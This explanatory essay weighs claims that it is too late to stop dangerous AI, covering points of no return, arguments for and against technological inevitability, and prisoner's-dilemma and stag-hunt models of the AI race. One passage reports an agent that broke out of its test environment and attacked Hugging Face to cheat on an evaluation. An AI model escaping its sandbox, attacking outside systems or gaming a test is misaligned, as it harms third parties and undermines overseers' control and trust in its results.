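# Is it already too late to stop dangerous AI? The competing claims and the evidence

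## What is said to be too late, and by whom

People who build, study and campaign against advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether it is already too late to keep it from becoming dangerous. In July 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, described a threshold that comes before any loss of human control. The world crosses it when less time remains before AI becomes uncontrollable than researchers need to work out how to control it. "Most of the people I talk to say we have already passed that point," he said on a podcast, according to Gardels's article in the magazine Noema, *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*. A campaigner writing that same month thought people still had options. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, Dickens (2026) granted that stopping AI development now "sounds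 hard" but argued that stopping it once AI has reached human level looks harder still. Both statements can be true, because even if safety research is running late, stopping development would give researchers more time.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches human ability across nearly all mental work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at it. Frontier AI means the most capable systems at a given time and the work of building them, most of which happens at a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. That work takes a lot of compute, the computing power used to train or run AI, which people count in operations or chips. A pause, or halt, is a temporary or open-ended stop to developing more capable AI. Pacing is a milder option that lets capabilities grow, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Much of that safety work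 concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want.

### The point of no return

The most useful definition of "too late" here comes from Kokotajlo (2020), *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, an October 2020 post on the forum LessWrong. Kokotajlo was addressing people who plan careers around forecasts of when AI might seize power. He thought they should plan around the point of no return instead of the date of takeover. The point of no return is the day when "we AI risk reducers" can no longer do much to lower the danger, and it might come years before AI seizes power.

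Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a superhuman AGI is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it, and rival developers who cannot be persuaded of the danger will soon release their own. In the second, many narrow and fairly weak AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them, while capabilities advance faster than alignment research. In the third, there is hardly any capable AI, but persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that no government or company will take the risk seriously. He added that influence might decline over several years, and that this might already have begun.

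His definition depends on who "we" are, since a point of no return for a few dozen safety researchers need not be one for the United States Congress. It also depends on the outcome, since people might become unable to prevent mass unemployment but still be able to prevent extinction. In the strictest sense, a point of no return is the moment after which no action still open to people could prevent a given bad outcome, whether or not anyone can see that outcome coming. Russell's threshold is looser, because someone who has crossed it can in principle cross back by slowing AI down or speeding up the work on control.

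### Four claims

People who call it too late may be making any of four claims, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

The inevitability claim is that someone will build AGI or superintelligence whatever anyone else decides. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the *New York Times* in 2019: "Technology happens because it is possible." Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist, quoted the remark in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025). The article also quotes the manifesto of effective accelerationism, a Silicon Valley movement in favour of faster technological progress: "This engine cannot be stopped." The start-up Mechanize has defended a similar view in an essay. None of these statements gives a date, and someone can accept them and still think a long delay is possible. According to Axios' *First look*,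 a July 2026 essay by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, treats superintelligence as inevitable but recommends delaying it until 2040.

The unstoppable-race claim is that nobody can get companies and states to halt or slow AI development soon enough, even if most of them want to. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, made this claim in an interview released on 6 January 2026. According to The Singju Post's (2026) transcript, he said he used to advise slowing AI down but had come to see that advice as pointless: "I can either be a spectator or a participant, but I can't stop it." Taken literally, that sentence is only about what Musk himself can do. One of his hosts, Peter Diamandis, went further and called a deliberate slowdown impossible, giving China as the reason.

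Russell's account of the same race is more conditional. He says the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they want to stop, but only if everyone else does too. He interprets this as a signal to governments to step in. One of the chief executives in the race told him that governments would act only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. That forecast is bleak, but it includes a circumstance in which the race would end.

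Even if the race can't be stopped, it doesn't have to end badly. Suppose there is never a treaty and every company runs at full speed, but researchers at one of them find a dependable method of alignment a year before they need it. Their rivals copy the method, and there is no catastrophe. Musk's plan is a version of this. He wants to participate so that he can "try to steer it in a good direction".

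Locked-in doom is the claim that catastrophe will follow whatever anyone does now. This is much stronger than a high estimate of the danger, and it is hard to find a named person who claims it without a hedge. Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* (2026), an opinion article from April, comes about as close as any. It includes a countdown towards humanity's end and predicts that AI will "probably" finish off the human species if nuclear war and climate change do not. It also says that a superior intelligence "may" want to take over. These hedges leave room for action that could prevent the catastrophe, which locked-in doom rules out.

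Catastrophe could become unavoidable before people lose control of AI. In Kokotajlo's example of the boxed AGI, the machine has done nothing yet and its makers can still switch it off. Catastrophe is already unavoidable because other developers will release their own AGIs and no one can persuade them not to in time.

The last of the four claims, that control has already been lost, is the easiest to check because it is about the present. The headline on Gardels's article comes close to this claim, but it goes beyond what Russell said in the passage quoted beneath it, where the loss of control is still in the future and lasting coexistence with safely designed AI remains possible. People also attribute the claim to Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher. In the editor's notes to an April 2026 interview with him, The Singju Post (2026) reported his belief that humanity "has already lost the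 battle for control over superintelligence", though the wording is the site's. According to the same notes, he also urges a turn to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, before superintelligence arrives, which assumes that someone can still make that change.

The most vivid evidence for lost control came in July 2026, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of its test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on an evaluation. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, pointed out that the models were pursuing a task people had set them and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. So the company temporarily lost control of what the agent did, but not of whether it ran. The episode provides little evidence about whether developers could also shut down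 a more capable system.

### "Event horizon" and "singularity"

Two of the best-known remarks in this dispute sound like announcements that a point of no return has passed. In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole, and nothing inside it can escape. The singularity, a term the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped popularise in 2005, is the moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence and the course of technology becomes impossible to predict.

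Altman wrote in his June 2025 blog essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Fortune (2025) took the horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself, but Altman's claim was more guarded. He described researchers using AI to do AI research faster, called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" (AI building more capable AI, which then builds the next), and said it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code unaided. The rest of the essay is mostly hopeful, predicting that the 2030s will bring abundant intelligence and energy but leave daily life much the same in the most important ways. Altman thought it was too late to stop the acceleration, which he welcomed. But he also listed solving the alignment problem as the first step on the best path forward, which makes sense only if the outcome is still open. He was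 similarly optimistic in July 2026, when he said "We are now, like, in the singularity" and predicted that superintelligence would be "hugely positive".

Musk made his remarks close together. Early in January 2026 he wrote on X that "we have entered the Singularity" and that "2026 is the year of the Singularity", according to Electrek (2026). In the interview released on 6 January he said "We're in the singularity" and added that he did not know what happens after the event horizon. The Italian news agency LaPresse (2026) reported that he called the singularity "a point of no return", but one on the way to an age of extraordinary abundance.

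He expected the transition to be bumpy, with social unrest and immense prosperity arriving together, but he left open whether AI would lead to catastrophe. He spoke of a benign scenario as something to assume, and of truth, curiosity and beauty as values that would lead AI to care about people. "Ultimately I decided to be fatalistic and look on the bright side of life," he told his hosts. He was fatalistic about the arrival of AI and its speed, but not about catastrophe.

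Neither man's remark is much use as a date, either. In the January interview Musk said he was already in the singularity but expected AGI later in 2026. Ma (2026) reported in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* that by February he was describing a social network for AI agents as the beginning of the singularity. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, he announced the singularity again. Electrek, which is openly hostile to him on the subject, notes that in 2024 he predicted AGI by 2025 and then pushed the date back a year.

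### Those who think a halt or a slowdown is still possible

The other camp is also divided. Its members all reject the claim that the AI race is unstoppable, but they disagree about how much AI development they want to stop and for how long.

The AI Futures Project, whose authors include Kokotajlo, asks for the least. It wants the United States and China to agree on a slowdown that each can verify, so that companies in several countries approach superintelligence slowly and in the open. Six years after he defined the point of no return, Kokotajlo evidently assumes that it has not passed. He is less sure that anyone will act. He told Axios that it is good to recommend what would help "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen". Someone can consistently believe that people are able to slow AI down while doubting that they will.

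People can think the danger is very high and still believe something can be done about it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has warned for many years that superintelligence could kill everyone. It wants governments to halt the race to build it by international agreement, and has drafted terms for one.

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, wants a treaty that would stop the training of the most capable general-purpose systems. "Pausing AI is not impossible" is the first sentence of PauseAI's *The Feasibility of a Pause*, which rests the case on past treaties, on public support and on the small number of firms that make advanced chips. The group's leaders set out what such a treaty would need in 2026. da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, listed five conditions:

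- a public mandate strong enough to reward leaders who sign
- agreement among elites that pausing is the responsible course
- political will in several major powers
- a technical and legal framework ready for use
- the capacity to turn a sudden opening, probably some shocking event, into political action

Da Rui and Fournes think they have already done a good part of the work of building a movement, and that with enough money they could organise the public in time to matter. They say politicians do not yet feel public pressure, and describe a member of the European Parliament who agreed with them but asked for more public support. The largest protest they had organised drew 300 people. The list is better read as a description of what a pause would take than as evidence that one is near.

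PauseAI's two texts also differ on whether a pause by one party would be enough. *The Feasibility of a Pause* suggests that a ban in the United States alone, or even in California alone, would pause cutting-edge development, because the rest of the world is far behind. Da Rui and Fournes do not consider a pause by one party a long-term solution. If they are right, the case that a pause is feasible depends much more on rival states reaching an agreement.

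Both texts call the belief that a pause is impossible self-fulfilling, because people who hold it do not try. If hardly anyone has tried to stop the race, the fact that it continues is little evidence of what a serious attempt would achieve. But this argument only weakens overconfident claims that a pause is impossible. It gives no reason to expect that an attempt would succeed.

Lovely, in the Guardian article of July 2025, opposes the inevitability claim most strongly. He maintains that no technology is inevitable and that invention results from deliberate human choices, whereas Altman and the accelerationists, as he reads them, treat it as a fact of nature. He argues that governments could order cloud-computing providers to stop training runs that break safety rules, with a threshold high enough to affect only developers able to spend more than $100 million on a single run, and that treaties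 could weaken the motive to race by sharing the benefits of advanced AI. He concedes that no one can be sure humanity will never build AGI if it lasts for many thousands of years, but he denies that this makes AGI imminent or resistance futile, because "whether we build AGI in five, 20 or 100 years really matters". The essay *AI is not inevitable*, which announced a new nonprofit called Evitable, takes the same side and describes the venture as a "bold bet that society will reject AI".

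## The argument that technology follows a fixed course

Lovely treats invention as a matter of choice. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) defends the opposite view in detail. The three are the founders of Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the course of civilisation, at least roughly, so humanity will develop much the same technologies in much the same order whatever people choose now. They compare this course to a stream running into a valley. Barriers can slow the stream but cannot keep it from reaching the valley floor.

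They conclude that someone will build autonomous agents able to take over virtually every human job. This inevitability claim is a cheerful one, since they expect abundance and longer lives, and nothing in their argument implies a catastrophe. The argument has four premises:

1. Each technology depends on earlier ones, and once the prerequisites exist someone soon invents it. The evidence is that inventors working apart often make the same discovery.
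2. Societies with no contact arrive at the same basic technologies, because a problem often has only one efficient solution.
3. Governments can hold back a technology only when something else does the same job about as well and nearly as cheaply.
4. Nothing else does what AI can do, so countries that refuse it will fall far behind, and attempts to ban it will only delay it.

They also reject a compromise in which AI only assists human workers. Someone using a vacuum cleaner has to be in the room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They expect fully autonomous systems to win in the long run because the need for a human limits how much work assistive tools can do.

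### Simultaneous invention

Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily (2025), says it is common for people to invent the same thing independently at about the same time. He gives the example of the light bulb, which Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented in 1880. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium. Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each ran a jet engine in 1937. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones.

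If Bell had given up, Gray would probably have produced the telephone at about the same time. So Barnett and his co-authors have good reason to say that a single inventor, or a single AI company, achieves little by abstaining while others carry on. But everyone on such a list of paired inventors wanted to make the invention, and nobody was trying to stop them, so the list cannot show what happens when a ban covers everyone who could do the work. It also leaves out feasible ideas that no one took up, so it cannot show how many of those there are.

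Systematic counts also suggest that simultaneous discovery is much rarer than the famous cases imply. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several of these counts. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over a project's whole life. In structural biology between 1999 and 2017, teams independently worked on the same protein in 2.9% of cases. At the US patent office, disputes over who invented something first affected at most about 0.02% of patents.

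If a researcher drops an idea and there is a 2% to 3% chance each year that someone else will publish it, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is roughly 54% to 67% (0.97²⁰ to 0.98²⁰). This assumes that the yearly chance stays constant and that all ideas are alike, neither of which is quite right.

Evidence from periods of isolation supports the same conclusion. During the First World War, scientists cited work from the enemy side 85% less, and the two sides' research topics diverged further each year. Near the end of the Cold War, Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, asked a Soviet colleague about a problem that had stumped him for 20 years. He learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems.

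These findings are evidence against a general law that people promptly take up every ripe idea, but they are much weaker evidence against applying that claim to AGI. New Things Under the Sun concludes that independent discovery is relatively common when people can tell in advance that an idea will be big, and several of the world's richest companies already believe AGI will be.

Barnett and colleagues give GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI trained in 2022, as an example from AI. They estimate from the revenue of the chip designer Nvidia that enough compute for such a model first became available around 2020. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, described a mechanism behind such timing in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He said that basic insights about neural networks came early and had to wait for cheap compute. If they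 had come late, compute would have been so cheap that any doctoral student could have hit on them. A breakthrough therefore tends to come within a certain window of time.

In *Technocalvinism*, Drago (2025) evidently thinks people can greatly change when AI advances arrive. Drago, who co-founded the AI start-up Workshop Labs, named the essay after John Calvin's doctrine that God decides in advance who will be saved. He points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return, and he thinks Google passed up profit when it published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In his view, such choices have brought artificial general intelligence (AGI) decades closer. Even if they brought it only a few years closer, people have had real influence over when it arrives. But all his examples are of people speeding AI up, which one company can do alone, whereas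 slowing it down takes the cooperation of many.

### Isolated societies

When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. Barnett and his co-authors infer that societies have little freedom in how they develop, because only certain tools and institutions work.

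Drago disputes this premise using the example of the wheel, which its proponents list among the things that distant civilisations invented independently. Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but did not use them for transport, even though the Maya built paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long. Drago rejects the usual explanation, that Mesoamericans had no suitable draught animals, because people could have pushed barrows and carts, and because the Inca had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He adds that the Greeks built a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nobody built anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century AD.

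This refutes the claim that societies develop the same technologies in the same order. A determinist can still make the weaker claim that useful technologies eventually reach everyone, as the wheel did in Mexico. Drago calls this weaker claim unfalsifiable, and he is right that a prediction without a deadline can never be proved wrong.

His cases, however, offer little support for the hope that AI can be stopped. The Aztecs had no neighbours with carts, so going without them did not put the Aztecs at a disadvantage. Their empire fell about two years after Spaniards arrived with ships, steel and guns, although the Spaniards' local allies and smallpox did much of the damage. Pressure from a better-equipped rival is a stronger reason than convergence to expect people to pursue a powerful technology.

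### Technologies without substitutes

Barnett and his co-authors anticipate the objection that the United States nearly gave up nuclear power. They answer that a country without reactors can burn coal or gas, and argue that the real test is a technology with no substitute. They cite nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to limit them, and the American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, which collapsed within five years. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" to those who adopt it.

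As Drago points out, this thesis is narrower than their original one. They first claimed that technologies emerge almost spontaneously as soon as conditions allow, but now they claim only that decisive technologies are sure to emerge. This change weakens their claim that civilisation follows a single course. It weakens their conclusion about AI much less, because AI is a strong candidate for a decisive technology.

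Human cloning is a harder case for Mechanize, which accepts that it looks like a genuine counterexample. Mechanize argues that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a competitive edge, and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. That is plausible, but it raises the question of what would count against the theory. A clear counterexample would be a technology that people knew how to build, that promised a large and quick advantage, and that had no substitute, but that nobody built. Yet whenever people forgo a technology, a defender of the theory can say that the advantage must have been too small or too slow. Drago makes the same complaint, writing that on the Mechanize view a technology's usefulness "merely flows from the order it was developed".

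The complaint is fair, but one could repair the theory by estimating a technology's advantage before checking whether anyone built it, perhaps from what generals and engineers of the time expected. Barnett and colleagues do not do this for any of their cases. They offer a few restrictions that failed, which is not enough to show how often restrictions fail.

If their theory allows for a generation of restraint on cloning, it does not by itself rule out a generation of restraint on AI, and thirty more years would help safety researchers enormously. They would presumably reply that AI brings benefits far sooner than cloning. That is true of the AI that companies sell now, but a developer who expected to lose control of a superintelligence would have reason to doubt that they would receive the benefits.

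Drago also argues that people could create a substitute for full automation. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels, and he wants similar support for AI that assists people, including powerful systems for particular fields and models that each serve a single user. Energy is an odd precedent to use against Barnett and his co-authors, who already grant that people can choose among energy sources, but it does show that deliberate effort can produce a substitute where none existed. A technology that is irreplaceable today may therefore not stay so. It is much less certain that assistive AI could keep up with autonomous AI. Drago admits that both visions are speculative, and part of his case was that AI agents were still clumsy in October 2025. They are far less clumsy now.

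### Competition as the driving force

In 2015, while he was an academic, Dafoe offered a better explanation of why some technologies are hard to refuse. He called it military–economic adaptationism. Most historians and sociologists of technology had by then turned against technological determinism, the family of views on which technology develops by its own logic and shapes society. When they looked closely at how people came to design the bicycle or the aeroplane, they found rival visions, dead ends and human decisions.

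Dafoe thinks such close studies miss patterns that appear only over long periods. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, he imagined scientists who know that wind and thrown rocks make waves. A colleague notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead and correctly concludes that the Moon raises it, but the others dismiss the idea because the colleague cannot explain how.

Dafoe's own explanation is selection. A new technology "merely opens the door", he said, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore the technology at first, but if one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others eventually have to copy that group or lose resources to it. This seldom requires a war, because people foresee the threat and act on it.

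Dafoe's main case is Japan. He says the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without the technology for roughly 200 years. Then in 1853 Commodore Perry of the United States arrived with steamships and cannon to demand trade. After fifteen years of upheaval, Japan set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Dafoe argues that the Japanese had made a real choice, but that it could last only until the Western powers decided to force a different one on them.

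Competition works this way only under certain conditions. The technology must give its adopters an advantage over everyone else, and at least one group must adopt it. That group must also be able to reach those who refuse, and the sea made Japan hard to reach. The pressure also takes time to work, so over a few years the decisions of particular people may matter more. Dafoe grants that military competition has declined and that the world now has more culture in common, but he thinks the pressure persists. He points to how readily politicians respond to claims that their country is losing ground to an adversary.

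For AI, these conditions are a reason to doubt that one country or company could stop alone. If the United States halted and China did not, the United States would be in Japan's position, but without the distance that protected Japan. Every country able to build frontier systems could still halt together, because no outsider would be left to threaten them as Perry threatened Japan. Whether such a halt could hold depends on what a member would gain by cheating and whether the others would notice, neither of which can be inferred from Dafoe's theory.

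Under this theory, competition does not necessarily select for anything good. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe added the environment as a further test, because a society can outcompete its rivals and still fail to sustain itself in its surroundings. Competing states could likewise all adopt a technology that ruins them.

Dafoe still thinks AI safety research is a very good bet, above all on problems that companies would not otherwise solve in time, such as AI systems that hide their aims. He compares the research to inventing the seat belt before the car. But he warns that it is hard to change the order in which technologies arrive, partly because the market would have supplied some of the safety work anyway. Companies need AI assistants that behave well, so without safety researchers the main method of training models on human feedback might have arrived only about two years later than it did.

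### Delaying and preventing

Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use. Their position requires this concession, because they invite engineers to help them speed up automation, and people who can speed it up can presumably also slow it down.

This concession matters more than anything else in their essay to the question of whether it is too late. The inevitability claim is that someone will eventually build AGI. Safety requires that researchers learn how to control AGI before then. Suppose that AGI would otherwise arrive in five years and that the safety work will take twelve. With a delay of eight years, AGI still arrives, but in year thirteen, a year after researchers have learned to control it. It is not too late as long as people can still do something that could make the safety work finish first.

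Delay does not always help. If researchers can learn to control advanced systems only by experimenting on them, delaying those systems also delays the methods for controlling them. If no method of control is possible, delay only postpones the catastrophe, and preventing it would require a permanent ban. Barnett and his co-authors make neither argument. They oppose delay because they expect automation to bring medical cures and great wealth. That is a reason not to want a delay, but it has no bearing on whether one is possible.

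Other critics of the essay reply that a few people and moments have most of the influence over history. On 26 September 1983, Soviet warning systems reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. If he had reported an attack, the Soviet Union might have retaliated. These critics infer that small accidents add up and lead to widely different histories.

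This argument does not show that accidents determine whether technologies arrive, because accidents can also cancel out. Gray had a telephone ready if Bell dropped out, and Dafoe notes that Germany and Japan returned to their pre-war paths of economic growth within a decade of their devastation. Petrov did not make nuclear missiles any less available, but he may have prevented a nuclear war. The critics are therefore right that a technology can arrive on schedule and leave the most important outcome undecided.

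*Water Above the Ocean*, by a self-described technodeterminist, makes a more careful version of this reply. The writer agrees that technology strongly shapes a society. Rice, for instance, needs irrigation that a large group controls, while wheat suits family farms. But the writer disputes the comparison to a stream, because not all water reaches the sea. Some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years, and the Amish still exist despite the incentives of modern life. The Amish are a weak example, since they live inside a powerful country that shields them from the military side of the competition Dafoe describes, and the writer admits that stronger neighbours would have conquered such a society in feudal times.

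One writer compares AI development to the end of the British Empire. The writer thinks the United States, Canada, Australia and India were all going to become independent sooner or later. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, while India's independence came with hundreds of thousands of deaths and the displacement of millions. The writer does not want the United States to stop AI development alone, and expects decent odds of a good future, but argues that speeding up increases every risk of the transition because it leaves society less time to prepare. This argument refutes the claim that nothing important is left to decide.

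In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gives a careful statement of the idea that people cannot hold a technology back for ever. Under his technological completion conjecture, if efforts to develop science and technology "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. How long they could delay a technology is a separate question.

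Because of this proviso, the conjecture would not apply after extinction, a permanent collapse or a lasting decision to give up research. It also doesn't specify when capabilities will be obtained or by what route. Bostrom accepts that if history were re-run, there might be no Industrial Revolution, only a slow trickle of invention. He adds that obtaining a capability does not determine whether or how people will use it.

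He names two ways the conjecture could be false. Some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve, however long people tried. Or people might never develop a technology within their power, even though research continued. A permanent ban on superintelligence, with research continuing in every other field, could be an exception of the second kind.

Bostrom does not rule out such exceptions, but he gives a reason to expect few of them. General progress in instruments and understanding can make a neglected technology so easy to develop that even a tiny effort will produce it. With AI, cheaper compute and better algorithms would let smaller and smaller groups carry out a forbidden training run. A permanent ban would have to grow stricter over time, but a temporary one would have to hold only until researchers can control AGI.

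## Game models of the race and when they allow a halt

Dafoe's theory gives a reason why one country could not safely stop alone. People who call the race unstoppable usually make a stronger claim, that every rival would keep racing even though all would be better off if everyone stopped. Russell thinks the heads of the AI companies are in this position, which he calls a prisoner's dilemma. Gardels reports Russell as saying that a company that held back its next system until it had solved the control problem would go out of business, and that its investors would fire the chief executive.

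Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" that stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, is "fundamentally untenable". The essay came out on 26 January 2026, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026). Amodei argued that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. He also argued that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, because the technology is worth too much to them and nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a stop. He still thought the odds of overcoming the risks were good. His position changed later in the year, but the January argument is still the clearest short case that a halt cannot hold.

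Both arguments depend on what a rival would do if it were sure the others had stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has two simple games that lead to different answers.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) recounts that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at the research organisation RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. Police question two suspects separately. Suppose that each serves one year if both stay silent and five years if both talk. If only one talks, that one goes free and the other serves ten years. Each suspect does better by talking, whatever the other does. If the other stays silent, talking means going free instead of serving one year, and if the other talks, it means serving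 five years instead of ten. So both talk and serve five years, although each would have served only one if both had stayed silent. Promising each other to stay silent doesn't help, because each still gains by breaking the promise.

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Half a stag is better than a rabbit, so a hunter who expects the other to go after the stag should do the same, but one who expects the other to chase rabbits should chase rabbits too. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, or Nash equilibria, in which neither hunter gains by changing only their own choice. Both prefer the stag, and they need only enough confidence in each other to choose it.

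Russell reports that some chief executives would stop if everyone else agreed to. This fits either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, since even a player in a prisoner's dilemma would sign an agreement that bound both sides. The two games differ in whether a company would secretly carry on once it knew its rivals had stopped.

### A worked example

The following numbers are only illustrative. Two states can each race to build superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 60. A state that wins the race safely gets 100, and the loser gets 0. If either state races, a disaster happens with probability *d*, and each state loses 200. If both race, each has an even chance of winning. The table gives the average payoff to a state for each combination of choices.

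| | The rival holds | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds** | 60 | −200*d* |
| **The state races** | 100 − 300*d* | 50 − 250*d* |

If *d* is 0.05, a state whose rival holds gets a payoff of 85 by racing and 60 by holding. If the rival races, the state gets 37.5 by racing and −10 by holding. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

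If *d* is 0.2, racing alone yields only 40, less than the 60 from holding together, so a state that trusts its rival to hold should hold too. The two payoffs are equal when 100 − 300*d* is 60, at a *d* of about 0.13. Above that level, holding together is stable and the game is a stag hunt. Mutual racing is also stable, because against a rival that races, racing yields 50 − 50*d* more than holding, which is positive unless disaster is certain.

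When *d* is above 0.13, the outcome depends on what each state believes about the other, and both may race only because each expects the other to. A state does better to hold if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold is greater than (50 − 50*d*)/(10 + 250*d*). This threshold is about 67% when *d* is 0.2 and about 19% when *d* is 0.5.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, uses nearly the same set-up, except that a world in which nobody builds superintelligence is worth zero. The switch then depends only on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. If they are equally large, a treaty is stable once the chance of disaster passes 50%. That threshold falls to 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

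In the paper, as in the worked example, the cost of losing to a rival doesn't affect this threshold, but it does affect how much trust a halt requires. If the loser gets −100 instead of 0, a state facing a *d* of 0.2 has to be 80% sure its rival will halt, instead of 67%. Fear of a Chinese or American victory therefore makes a halt harder to reach in this model, but still possible.

### More teams and more information

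The best-known formal model of an AI race, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), gives no team the option of stopping. Several teams compete to build the first AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, skill minus safety, wins. Its AI then works with a probability equal to its level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures enmity, so when *e* is 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

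When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*) for *n* teams, or zero if that figure is negative. With full enmity and a μ of 1, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, because each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting corners. An exception is when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a lot. Only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

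The risk can rise when teams know more about their own and each other's skill. With two teams, full enmity and a μ of 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any skill levels, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. A leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety work to stay ahead. But when enmity is low and skill matters little, full information can be safer than each team knowing only its own skill.

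Someone always builds the AI in this model, so we can't use it to judge whether rivals would ever halt. It does give reasons to merge projects and reduce hostility between them, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend.

### Models in which states can hold back

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from the assumptions behind the case for racing. Superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states know this and care most about survival. They argue that these assumptions make racing a bad idea:

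- A rival that expected permanent subjection might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished.
- A system strong enough to defeat a superpower's army could also destroy the state that lost control of it.
- If the leader did keep control, the few people in charge of the system could override the country's democratic institutions.

One model treats the race as a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In its example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its cooperating rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

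But they also describe a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, an outcome it considers equally disastrous. It should then build, and holding back would be justified only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Their conclusion that cooperation is achievable therefore depends heavily on how far each side can reassure the other.

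Abraham and colleagues work out when one game turns into the other. Two countries each choose a careful or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to arrive gets *A* and the second gets *B*. A careful country facing an accelerating one comes first with probability *x*, less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) − *c*. If *A* is worth 100 more than *B* and *x* is 0.2, the gain is 30 − *c*, so mutual care is stable only if *c* is more than 30.

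They also let the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation can then survive even when *c* is low, if careful development earns better returns in the meantime and AGI still seems far off. As AGI gets closer, those returns count for less. Countries that think the danger is small would find an agreement easier to keep early than late.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add a leader and a laggard. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none, and ask how bad catastrophe must be, relative to the value of a safe win, for a state to benefit from pausing. If the rivals are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and both are fairly sure how the race would go, their formulas make a mutual pause stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Mutual racing also remains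 stable until the ratio reaches about 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty about the race lowers the threshold for a stable pause to about 0.8, because neither side can count on winning a sprint.

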